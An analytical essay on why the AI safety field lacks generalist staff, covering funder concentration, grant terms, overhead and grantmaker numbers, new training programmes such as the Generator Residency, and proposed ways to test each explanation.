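If one funder supplies most of the money, any kind of training its staff overlook will struggle to find another backer. If grants are short or tied to a project, an employer can't promise a programme manager a job beyond the next cohort. Grantmakers may favour research because they can judge a paper more easily than they can judge administration. They may dislike paying for overhead (management, finance and other costs not tied to one project), which covers many generalists' salaries. They may have kept organisations so small that few management jobs existed. Or there may be too few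 grantmakers to look for new kinds of programme, so they renew the ones they know.

### One large funder

Manifund, a website where people post funding proposals in public, keeps a tally of the field's donors. The table gives the figures in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
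| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32M | about $138M |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and should supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough because the list counts some money twice and Coefficient Giving doesn't publish all its grants. The 2026 share also depends on Manifund's guess about the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its AI grants. Without that guess, that share would be 62%.

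There are fewer independent donors than the table suggests. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz also funds $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, is poorly placed to support some worthwhile organisations and areas. It says that, partly for this reason, it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. The post is an appeal to donors, but if the claim is even roughly right, money from other funders is much scarcer than the total suggests.

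Generalist training does not appear to be one of the excluded areas. Coefficient Giving's call for capacity-building proposals covers fellowships, internships, residencies and bootcamps, according to the grants-listing site Granted AI. Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant* adds that the call includes people from fields outside computer science. A residency for operations staff would therefore seem to qualify. But the call's examples of past grants include BlueDot's courses and the MATS research programme, so a reader might well conclude that the funder wants similar programmes.

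### What the grants pay for

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team more than tripled its giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A member of the funder's capacity-building team reports that the capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The largest funder therefore spent about as much on capacity building as on technical research, which counts against the idea that it neglects everything except research, although some of the capacity-building money went to effective altruism groups and work on other catastrophic risks.

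The published records don't show how much of that $150 million went to training researchers and how much to training anyone else. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $50 million to Kairos, which runs both a research programme and programmes for fieldbuilders. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records a $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI whose title includes both research and field-building, though its description begins with the expansion of a technical research team.

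Larger databases have the same problem. Manifund's Trace sorts $3.5 billion of grants by cause, and Manifund (2026) warns that an AI system assigned most of the tags and may have made mistakes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) also sorted 89 organisations by cause, after a brief look at their websites. Under either system, a fellowship for administrators and one for machine-learning engineers could both be labelled AI safety.

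If every fellowship place cost the same, programmes outside research would get about 12% of fellowship spending (300 of some 2,550 places). This estimate is very rough, and their true share may be higher, since a residency in Berkeley costs far more per person than a part-time online research project.

Several smaller funders are easier to classify because they pay only for research. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 research projects in 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, after calls for proposals on subjects such as cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, offers $5 million for researchers' hours, computing costs and conference travel. Such grants could pay for a programme manager only as part of the cost of someone else's research project.

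### Judging a proposal

Funders can check a researcher's record quickly, and no prize in programme management would reassure them as quickly as a major research prize. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, 12 days after their first conversation.

For training programmes, though, the difference is smaller than it looks. Coefficient Giving's chief executive praised MATS for its low admission rate and the large share of its alumni who work in the field. An operations fellowship could report both figures once it had some graduates. It would start without a record, but so did MATS, which was a student side project when it received its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019. A funder that took that risk could take a similar one on a programme for generalists.

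### Short grants and long jobs

MATS had to raise money one cohort at a time in its early years. The entries below come from Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* and *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*, the FAR.AI record, Manifund's bulletin, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Average per year |
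|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, third cohort | $1.5M | one cohort | not applicable |
| MATS, fourth cohort | $1.2M | one cohort | not applicable |
| FAR.AI, 2025 | $28.7M | three years | $9.6M |
| BlueDot Impact, 2025 | $25.6M | three years | $8.5M |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $68M | three years | $22.7M |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | over $70M | two years | over $35M |

Funding one cohort at a time suits research fellows better than the staff who support them. A fellow needs a stipend for a few months, but an experienced manager with a family probably wants to know that the job will exist next year. Short grants could therefore fund plenty of research training while deterring the people needed to run it.

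Not every organisation has had this problem. In 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million over five years. By 2025 and 2026, several established organisations had two or three years of funding. Small and new organisations still get much less. BlueDot, itself a grant recipient, now offers new projects Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for six to twelve months.

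*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which covers grants up to 2023, puts the median AI safety grant at $265,000 for Open Philanthropy and $23,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supported individuals and small projects. It also suggests that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary, including benefits, office space and other expenses. At that rate, a generalist on a $120,000 salary would cost $240,000 a year. The median Open Philanthropy grant would pay for about 13 months of their work, and the median Long-Term Future Fund grant for about five weeks.

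The FTX Future Fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. Anyone considering leaving a secure job for a grant-funded organisation could reasonably take the risk of losing funding into account.

### Overhead

*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2009), by the consultants Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, describes how charities come to underinvest in administration. Funders start with unrealistic ideas of what it costs to run an organisation. Charities respond by spending too little on systems and managers and reporting even less than they spend, which reinforces the funders' ideas. Four youth charities reported overhead of 13% to 22% of spending, while the true figures were 17% to 35%.

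Later research supports parts of this account. Lecy and Searing (2015) examined 25 years of American non-profits' financial data and found that reported overhead had fallen, mostly because of cuts to administration. Falling overhead could also mean rising efficiency, so the trend alone doesn't prove that charities were starved. Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014) wrote to 40,000 potential donors. More gave when told that another donor had already covered the overhead than when told that the same donation would match gifts or serve as seed money. Donors apparently wanted their own money to go to the cause, even if someone else's paid for overhead.

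If AI safety funders behave like this, employers would have trouble paying for operations staff, which could explain the missing procedures that some interviewees described. But there is little direct evidence that they do. The Foresight Institute capped overhead at 10% in a 2026 call that typically offered grants of $30,000 to $100,000. A $100,000 grant could therefore include at most $10,000 for overhead, which is one month's salary for someone earning $120,000 a year.

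The largest funder often attaches fewer restrictions to its grants. BlueDot's three-year grant is for general support, so BlueDot can spend it on an accountant as well as a course. Several 2022 grants to organisations such as the Alignment Research Center were also for general support. Overhead is therefore more likely to be underfunded at small organisations that depend on project grants. Testing this would require overhead figures for a range of AI safety non-profits, which nobody seems to have published.

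A preference for low overhead may have affected Coefficient Giving itself. In a letter, its chief executive says he is proud that it moves more money and makes more grants per employee than most funders of its size, and that he wants to keep its staffing light. He also calls grantmakers' time scarce.

### From restraint to rapid growth

Ryan Kidd's complaint that grantmakers sometimes held back young organisations is hard to check, because a grants database records what an organisation received but not what it asked for. If he is right, grantmakers would have reduced the openings for generalists by keeping organisations too small to need many managers.

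Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to propose larger budgets, including higher salaries. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving adds that not every organisation should grow.

Extra funding may worsen the shortage of managers even if it relieves another shortage. If each manager can supervise five to ten people, an organisation that grows from 15 staff to 45 needs three to six more managers, possibly within two years, which is too soon for a new training programme to supply them. Higher salaries could attract experienced managers from other fields, if employers don't spend the extra money mainly on researchers.

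### Too few grantmakers

In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time investigating and recommending AI safety grants. They spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The funders in Manifund's tally expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, an average of about $31 million per grantmaker if there are 60 and $62 million if there are 30. In a recruitment post that spring, Coefficient Giving said a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

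Such figures are useful for recruitment and may exaggerate what one more person would add. A new grantmaker could move $30 million by taking over renewals that colleagues would have approved anyway. According to the recruitment post, however, the money would usually stay in an account for another year without the extra hire.

Grantmaking is generalist work, so the lack of grantmakers is part of the generalist shortage as well as a possible cause of it. Coefficient Giving was looking for grantmakers and "senior generalists" in the same hiring round, and extended the deadline because too few people had applied. It said its rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned.

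Someone who had recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund replied to the post, asking why so many bright applicants were still rejected. They had heard that the job required about six years' experience. The original poster answered that recent graduates had done well as generalist grantmakers, but that the team could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Another commenter noted that the graduates he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. A lack of supervisors and a reliance on familiar credentials, which other AI safety employers also describe, may therefore be limiting the supply of grantmakers.

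The shortage affects which programmes get money. Coefficient Giving says that helping to create a new organisation takes far more work per dollar at first than expanding support for an existing one, though it may produce better results later. A busy grantmaker can renew a research fellowship in much less time than it takes to design an operations fellowship and find someone to run it.

Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance projects, partly so that staff could spend more time finding and starting projects themselves. *Request for Proposals* shows that the call had covered training programmes and general support as well as research. Granted AI says similar calls are likely in future. The closure made it harder for founders whom Coefficient Giving didn't know to get funding. But an open call can't fund a programme that the field needs if nobody applies to start it.

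Some evidence suggests that the shortage is easing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving had about 30 grant staff working on AI safety in July and 43 in November. The two editions may have used different counting methods, since their totals for all grant staff rose from 70 to 119. On 15 October, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles, a month after the organisation had said that staff time was the main limit on its work. It may have filled its vacancies, or it may merely have been between hiring rounds.

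### Plenty of money, but not for everything

The most obvious objection to the funding explanation is that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, already pays people to solve this problem. Its capacity-building team had 11 staff in early 2026, about a third of its AI grantmaking capacity, and has funded MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and many others in the field agree that people are scarcer than money.

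*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* points out that shortages of money and talent are hard to separate. A lack of money may look like a lack of talent if people can't reach employers' standards because nobody pays for their training. The reverse can happen when donors hold back money because they see too few promising projects.

Funding for one purpose can also shrink while total funding grows. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025. In the same year, Coefficient Giving increased its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding from $168 million to $351 million. A newcomer who needed $30,000 to try out fieldbuilding may have found money harder to get, although the field as a whole had much more of it.

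BlueDot has since filled part of this gap. By November 2026, it had awarded 95 grants for career changes, worth $5.7 million in total, or about $59,000 each. These could help generalists with no savings. But they support the person changing career, whereas much of the burden of taking on a beginner falls on the organisation that supervises them.

Small projects face a similar problem. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced a public database of funding opportunities, argues that large funders are best at making large grants to repeat recipients and people in their networks. In its first round, grantmaking.ai received 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91. The $1 million available funded 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000 each, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing in that round. Funding those 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less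 than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Some of these projects may have found money elsewhere, and there is no published count of how many would have trained generalists.

Even organisations that Coefficient Giving admires can run short of money. Its recruitment post lists several reasons: they may want money from other donors, which is harder to find; their extra projects may be good but not quite good enough to fund; or they may be waiting for a grantmaker to assess them. In the last case, a non-profit can have a vacancy it can't afford to fill while the money for it remains unspent.

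To show that generalist routes in particular lack money, someone would have to compare applications from founders with similar records, some proposing fellowships for researchers and others for operations staff. If funders rejected the operations fellowships more often, or gave them shorter grants, money for them would be scarce. If almost nobody proposed one, the field would lack founders rather than money. Funders have the rejected applications and could publish the numbers without naming anyone.

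The recent increase in funding also provides a partial test of whether lack of money was the main obstacle. If it was, organisations with several years of unrestricted funding should now find it easier to hire generalists than similar organisations on short project grants. If posts at both still stay empty for months, the cause is probably the supply of candidates or the way employers choose among them.

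### The money on its way

Forecasts of funding have been unreliable even a few months ahead. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, including $352 million in August alone. Recipients will spend much of this money over two or three years, so their budgets won't triple immediately.

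More funding may come from people who made their fortunes in AI. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new philanthropy but says it's unclear how much will arrive or when. Its recruitment post, however, said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, partly as investments. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* cites a model in which people connected to Anthropic provide $27 billion to $76 billion for causes that effective altruists support. The estimate is based on a company valuation of $380 billion and depends heavily on whether the founders keep their pledges to give away 80% of their wealth. Not all of that money would go to AI safety, so the range is better read as a possibility than as a forecast.

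So far, few large donors are new to the field. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field. Since then, the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years through a foundation that was already making grants.

Outsiders will have difficulty applying for much of the new money. Only six of the funders in Manifund's tally take general applications, and they account for about 8% of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving has open calls, including the one for capacity-building, but Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic finds most of its grants through its own research. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety and only three publicly named staff working on what it calls AI resilience. With so few people, a foundation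 will find it much easier to give $20 million to a well-known research group than to find 50 employers who would each train an operations assistant.

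## New programmes for generalists and the tests still to be run

Since April 2026, several organisations have begun training generalists themselves, so a funder no longer has to find dozens of employers willing to do it. Each programme removes an obstacle that someone has blamed for the shortage, so each is a rough test of one or more explanations. But nobody designed the programmes as experiments. A programme can fill its places, and its participants can like it and get jobs, without any change in who works in the field.

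### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation's *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* lists the seven programmes for people outside research that existed when the two organisations announced their own. Tarbell trains journalists, Frame trains communicators, and Pathfinder trains university organisers. Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab support founders. Horizon places people in American policy, and Talos places them in European policy. None of the seven mainly prepares people to run programmes or operations at an existing organisation.

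Kairos and Constellation planned the Generator Residency for 15 to 30 people at Constellation's office in Berkeley, from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents were to spend the first few weeks writing and refining project pitches while getting to know people in the building. They would then carry out a project, alone or in a group, with a budget, a stipend, seminars and mentors from organisations such as Redwood, METR and FAR.AI. Suggested projects included running a specialist conference, designing a fellowship for communicators, and building work tests and referral systems for two or three small organisations. Selected residents could stay for another three months.

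This design addresses two possible causes of the shortage. Residents spend nearly eleven weeks among people who hire, which should help if a lack of personal contacts is the obstacle. They also complete a piece of work at a third party's expense, which should help if employers refuse to pay to test newcomers. If residents do well afterwards, it will be hard to tell whether the contacts or the funded work made the difference.

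About two thirds of the 27 residents were recruiting, training or placing other people, by a rough count of the projects in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Two organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field and built a course on managing people, which new managers there usually learn by trial and error. At least five residents spent some or all of the summer working for somebody else: two were chiefs of staff, one worked on recruiting and strategy at METR, and two helped the AI Futures Project launch a publication. Employers can probably learn more from these five than from residents who ran their own projects.

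A commenter on *On revolutionary love in AI safety* worried that the field was filling up with generalists who run courses for other newcomers and have little connection to the core research. The mix of projects partly supports this worry. But a management course for existing staff or an effective recruiting system could help researchers quite directly.

The post describes BlueDot's May 2026 panel on generalist careers, where the audience included some people the residency had just rejected. They grew frustrated in the chat because recruiters who said they were desperate for talent seemed extremely selective. The panellists advised them on how to stand out from other applicants, which didn't address the complaint.

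Kairos and Constellation hope to place a majority of job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months of the programme's end, by late August 2027. They don't seem to have published the number of applicants or any placement results. They are taking expressions of interest for later cohorts.

The residency may also come too late to help most of the potential generalists the field loses. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, written by people involved in the residency, says that by far the biggest drop-off comes earlier, between understanding the field and having the record needed to get into a fellowship. This is an impression from people who think a lot about talent pipelines, and the post gives no figures for it.

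### Shorter courses, new tracks and career services

Gen Stream, a one-week course in London for about 15 junior generalists, is meant for people at that earlier stage. Participants do an individual work trial, which is evaluated, and then work in small teams on a problem facing a partner organisation. The course addresses the untested-newcomer explanation more directly than the other new programmes do, because participants leave with assessed work they can show to an employer. But a week is a short time to learn whether somebody can run a programme. SPAR, Kairos's research programme, has also added a category of generalist projects with mentors from several organisations.

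MATS runs the first cohort of its track for founders and fieldbuilders from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and some fellows may then continue for 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* describes a stream that requires strong motivation to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Applicants must also have either run something in AI safety, such as a research fellowship, or done impressive work elsewhere, such as five years at a top consultancy with above-average progression. The stream therefore accepts professional achievement in place of AI safety context. The track as a whole bears on the cultural explanation because it gives generalists a credential that employers already respect in researchers.

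Constellation's five-month Astra Fellowship pairs participants with senior advisers in several areas, including field-building. Constellation says it is seeking people who will found projects and organisations for the fellowship's new Strategy and Governance stream, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The stream might relieve a shortage of founders but increase demand for operations staff.

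Other services help people who already have careers. Successif advises mid-career and senior professionals who want to work on AI risk. High Impact Professionals and Consultants for Impact, which serves management consultants, cover a wider range of causes. All three mainly address the problem described by the network explanation, because they can tell outsiders what employers want and introduce them to those employers. Funding for this kind of work has grown. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports funding of about $13 million for 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers, compared with the roughly $5 million the funder had expected to spend.

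### Why placement rates don't show an effect

The usual evidence for a training programme is the share of its alumni who now work in the field. MATS says 75% of the people who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined over 600 profiles from nine fellowships and gives a preliminary finding that around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. But these programmes choose people with excellent prospects, many of whom would have found a job in the field anyway.

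A residency's placement rate doesn't show how many people it added to the field. Suppose that 20 of the 27 Generator residents look for jobs and 14 find one within a year (all of these numbers are invented except the 27). The placement rate would be 70%, and the residency would have met its goal. If 11 of the 14 would have found jobs without it, the residency produced three extra placements. If employers would otherwise have given two of those three posts to equally good candidates, the field gained one person. The placement rate would also be 70% if the field had gained all fourteen.

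*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. According to the audit, though, the programmes are small and move fast, and the people who run them generally have no training in evaluation.

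Kairos evaluated its own programmes with a more careful method than a survey. It had an AI agent search for past participants who now held full-time jobs in AI safety, and staff checked each case. They found around 80 people at what they considered core organisations. Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of these people had not attended any other organisation's programmes. That rules out help from other programmes, but these people might still have entered the field without Kairos.

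Placement is still worth measuring. A commenter on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, who had recommended donating to Horizon, argued that where fellows end up shortly after a talent programme is a better test of it than what they publish. That seems right, especially for generalists, who may publish nothing. But the test also needs a comparison group of similar people who didn't take part. Evaluators should check both groups more than once, since a programme that only gets people into jobs six months sooner would show a large effect at first and none later.

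### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the six explanations on four observations where they differ. "Sound selection" is the view that employers judge applicants well and few applicants are good enough. "No lasting gap" is the view that the shortage will end as the field grows.

| Explanation | Adding an insider's credentials to an identical application | Insiders and outsiders with equal test scores, a year after hiring | People just admitted to a generalist programme, compared with those just rejected | Employers who receive flexible multi-year grants |
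|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal networks | A known referee helps for every kind of job | Perform equally well | Get more jobs, mostly through people they met | Keep hiring the same kinds of people |
| Untested newcomers | Matters little once there is a detailed record of past work | Perform equally well | Get more jobs, above all those with good reports | Take on more beginners if the grant covers supervision |
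| Early culture | A research fellowship helps even for payroll or events | Perform equally well | Gain little unless the programme has research prestige | Spend most of the new money on researchers |
| Funding | No effect | No clear prediction | Gain little until employers can afford more posts | Create and fill more generalist posts |
| Sound selection | Helps only where the job needs context | Insiders do better where the job needs context | Gain little unless the programme teaches what was missing | Still leave posts empty |
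| No lasting gap | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Gain at first, then the others catch up | Fill posts more easily over time, as do employers without such grants |

More than one explanation in the table can be partly true, so the tests are more likely to show how much each cause matters than to eliminate all but one.

### Pooling the hiring records

The easiest test to run would use information that employers already have. About twenty organisations would use the same form for every generalist vacancy. For each applicant, they would record whether the person came through a referral, a headhunter or an advertisement, what experience they had inside and outside AI safety, which stage they reached and why they went no further. They would also record how long the post stayed open and who got it. Somebody outside the organisations would remove the names and combine the files.

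Comparing different groups' pass rates at each stage of hiring would show where employers are too strict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 referred applicants and 580 strangers apply for a job. The employer gives a work test to 10 of the referred applicants, of whom 3 pass, and to 29 of the strangers, of whom 15 pass. So 5% of strangers reach the test, and 52% of those who take it pass. For referred applicants, the figures are 50% and 30%. This employer should have tested more strangers and fewer referred applicants. If referred applicants passed the test at least as often as strangers, there would be no sign that the employer was too generous to them.

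The average pass rate for applicants from outside the network can mislead, because a few brilliant ones could raise it even if the next one considered had no chance of passing. An employer could check by testing 20 such applicants, chosen at random from those it would normally reject. If almost none passed, the network explanation would be much weaker for that job, at least among people who apply. Hiring records can't show whether it holds for people who never saw the advertisement.

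Data on candidates are currently scattered across organisations. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026) describes how a recruiter for Frame got names from another organisation's applicant pool by asking a contact there, waiting for a spreadsheet, searching it by hand and exporting the promising people. Talent Commons, a database that Kairos is building, could replace much of this process. Organisations would contribute information about applicants and participants who consent, and candidates could see their own profiles and opt out. According to Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations*, the database should let programmes like MATS, GovAI and Horizon share leads, and whoever runs it will also track placements.

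Kairos built Talent Commons to fill jobs. To be useful to researchers, it would need to keep full records of failed applications, not just a list of promising people. It might also increase the field's reliance on insiders, because if employers search the database before they advertise, a good administrator who has never applied to a participating organisation will be even harder to find.

Pooling records for several years would also show whether the gap lasts. If the typical generalist post took six months to fill in 2026 and two months in 2029, with no drop in the quality of hires, the shortage would have eased. Researchers would have to find that the new programmes' graduates took only a small share of the jobs before crediting growth rather than the programmes.

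### Changing one detail of an application

Hiring records can't separate the effect of a credential from the effect of the qualities that earned it. The experiment with fictional applications could separate them, while also testing for cultural bias and other explanations.

Each candidate might have run programmes for eight years and taken an introductory course in AI safety. The researchers would vary three things: whether someone the employer knows recommends the candidate, whether the candidate completed a research fellowship or an equally selective one in public administration, and whether a former supervisor supplies a detailed report. That makes eight combinations. Half the assessors would consider the candidates for a payroll job, and the other half for a job choosing fellows for a training programme.

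If a research fellowship helped candidates even for the payroll job, that would suggest assessors were responding to prestige rather than selecting soundly. If the untested-newcomer explanation is right, the supervisor's report should matter most, and the other details should matter less when assessors have a report to read. It would count against this explanation if assessors ignored the report. A preference for recommended candidates would be harder to interpret, since referrals can carry real information.

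No organisation holds these data, but a researcher could collect them in a few weeks with the help of perhaps 60 people who hire. These people would know they were being studied and might be fairer than usual. Sending fictional applications to real vacancies would avoid this problem, but it would waste the time of very small teams. Somebody in such a close-knit field would also probably ask the supposed referee about the candidate.

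A non-experimental version already exists for research fellows. In summer 2026, MATS scored how closely each applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering, and recorded which AI safety courses they had taken and how long they had been involved in the field. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines whether any of these measures predicted which applicants the programme's streams wanted. Even a strong relationship would be ambiguous, since applicants who are more involved may also be better candidates. The risk-ranking score is also an odd measure of motivation, because an applicant who cares deeply about AI risk but disagrees with the reference ordering would score badly.

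### Marking work tests blind

Employers could learn something similar from their real applicants by having two people from outside the organisation mark anonymous work tests against a scale written beforehand, while the usual panel marks the same tests alongside the full applications. Neither group would see the other's scores until both had drawn up a shortlist.

If outsiders did better under blind marking, the panel was probably relying on candidates' backgrounds. If both groups chose much the same people, favouritism in marking couldn't explain the shortage of qualified applicants, although the employer might still have excluded good people before the test. The employer could also check whether the test itself favours insiders by splitting it into two parts, one on the field's strategy and one on ordinary work, such as replanning an event that has lost its venue.

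Even with blind marking, a marker may recognise an insider's phrasing. Applicants can also get a language model to do a take-home test, so at least part of the test should be supervised. One vacancy with six finalists is too small a sample, so the same outside markers would have to mark tests from a dozen or more hiring rounds.

### Following hires for a year

Even a fair work test shows only who does well on the test. The dispute about context concerns how people do in the job, which only employers can find out.

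Each participating employer would record every new hire's test score and background, give all new hires the same induction, and log how many hours colleagues spent helping each one. After 3, 6 and 12 months, a reviewer who didn't know the person's background would check whether they met deadlines, how much of their work others had to redo, and which of their decisions went wrong. The employer would also report whether it would hire the person again.

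If outsiders performed as well as people from inside the field, that would refute the claim that these jobs need insiders. Clearly worse performance by outsiders, despite good induction, would support the claim. If outsiders started badly but caught up by the sixth month, context would matter, but an employer could teach it.

Employers' hiring choices can bias the comparison between insiders and outsiders. If an employer accepts only exceptional outsiders, those it hires may do better than insiders even though the average outsider would do worse. Comparing people with equal test scores removes only some of this bias, because the panel also saw things the score didn't capture. In a stronger version of the test, the panel would toss a coin whenever the two best finalists were an insider and an outsider it couldn't separate. Few directors would agree to this, though those who truly can't separate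 the finalists would lose nothing by it.

There may also be too few outsider hires to study. If outsiders got one in five of the roughly 50 operations and management jobs that non-profits advertise on the 80,000 Hours job board each year, there would be about ten such hires a year. Reaching 40 would take four years, unless unadvertised jobs added many more.

### Just above and just below the line

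Programmes could learn more about their effect by also tracking the applicants they reject. Applicants who narrowly got into the Generator Residency were probably much like those who narrowly missed out. If those admitted then got many more generalist jobs, the residency probably helped.

Kairos and Constellation hold the scores and could do this for the 2026 cohort without changing the programme. They would rank applicants by their original scores, take those just above and just below the cutoff, and find out what each of them was doing in August 2027. They would need to define a generalist job in advance and count everyone, not only "job-seeking" people, because someone who can't find a job may stop calling themselves a job-seeker.

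The main difficulty is the number of people. Suppose that 30% of rejected applicants get a relevant job within a year and that the programme raises this to 60%, which would be an enormous success. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.3, *p*₂ is 0.6 and *p̄* is their average, 0.45. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% if the programme does nothing. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The two terms in the square brackets add up to about 1.94, and 1.94² / 0.3² is about 42.

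So each group needs about 42 people, and a single cohort of 30 compared with 30 non-participants is too small. With the 27 people who took part in 2026 and 27 who didn't, the chance of detecting even an effect this large would be about 60%. If the programme raised placement only from 30% to 45%, each group would need about 163 people.

With 30 residents, a comparison group of about 70 rejected applicants would be large enough to detect the rise from 30% to 60%, provided they were as good as the residents. But Kairos and Constellation say that qualified generalists are rare, so the two organisations may struggle to find 70 more. Combining two annual cohorts would give 50 to 60 residents, but the results wouldn't be available until 2028.

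A lottery among everyone who met the standard would be better than a cut-off, because the people selected would differ from those not selected only by chance. A cut-off study has to adjust for the higher scores of people above the line, so it usually needs several times as many people as a lottery does. Applicants and funders may dislike a lottery, but it is no less fair than treating a score of 71 as meaningfully better than 70.

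Selection doesn't always follow a single cutoff. In the same MATS round, some applicants who hadn't qualified in the ordinary way advanced by special routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams later ranked about 11% of one such group, against about 19% of those who had advanced normally. These figures only measure who impressed the selectors, not who later did good work. But they show that a programme can keep records detailed enough to follow people who nearly missed out. A programme with special routes should analyse those applicants separately, because their scores didn't decide whether they got through.

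What happens to rejected applicants can distort the result in either direction. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that some give their near misses extra help. Horizon's accelerator, for example, invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to talent lists for employers. This help makes a programme look less effective, because the comparison group gets part of the treatment. Rejection can also drive people away. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a student who spent over two hours applying to a university AI safety course and lost interest in the field when it rejected him. If many people react this way, a programme will seem to work partly because it discouraged the people it rejected.

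If a large enough study found no difference, it would count against both the network and the untested-newcomer explanations, which predict that contacts and a record of work should help. Defenders of these explanations could reply that the programme had supplied too few contacts or too little of a record. If admitted people did better, the researchers would still need to find out how they got their jobs. Introductions from people they met in Berkeley would favour the network explanation, while offers from strangers who had read about their projects would favour the untested-newcomer explanation. The residency could also give a randomly chosen half of its residents a detailed written assessment to send to employers. This would test directly whether more information about candidates helps them get hired, but with about 14 people in each half it would take many cohorts.

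### Before and after a flexible grant

Researchers could use the recent multi-year grants to test the funding explanation. They would pair each AI safety non-profit that received at least two years of unrestricted money in 2025 or 2026 with one of similar size and age that still depended on short project grants. They would then compare how many generalist jobs each offered, how many it filled and how long it took to fill them, for two years before the grant and two years after.

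Counting only vacancies would give a misleading result. Suppose an organisation has three generalist posts before its grant and fills two, then creates eight afterwards and fills five. Its director may well report that the shortage has got worse, because three posts are now empty instead of one, even though the organisation has filled more than twice as many. The funding explanation predicts more filled posts, and would be wrong if the new ones stayed empty despite competitive pay. Spending nearly all of the new money on researchers would fit the cultural explanation better, though the organisation might simply need more researchers.

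The study needs data from both funders, who know the dates and terms of grants, and employers, who know their vacancies. Funders give long grants to organisations they already consider well run, which probably hire well anyway, and this would bias the results. Comparing these organisations with ones that won a similar grant a year later would reduce this bias, because the funder judged those good enough too. An employer that receives a large grant may also hire another employer's operations manager. Comparing the two would then show a big difference, although the field had gained nobody.

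### Comparisons with neighbouring organisations

Some explanations are based on features that AI safety non-profits share with the rest of effective altruism, and others on features of AI safety itself. Two outside comparisons could help to distinguish between these two kinds of explanation.

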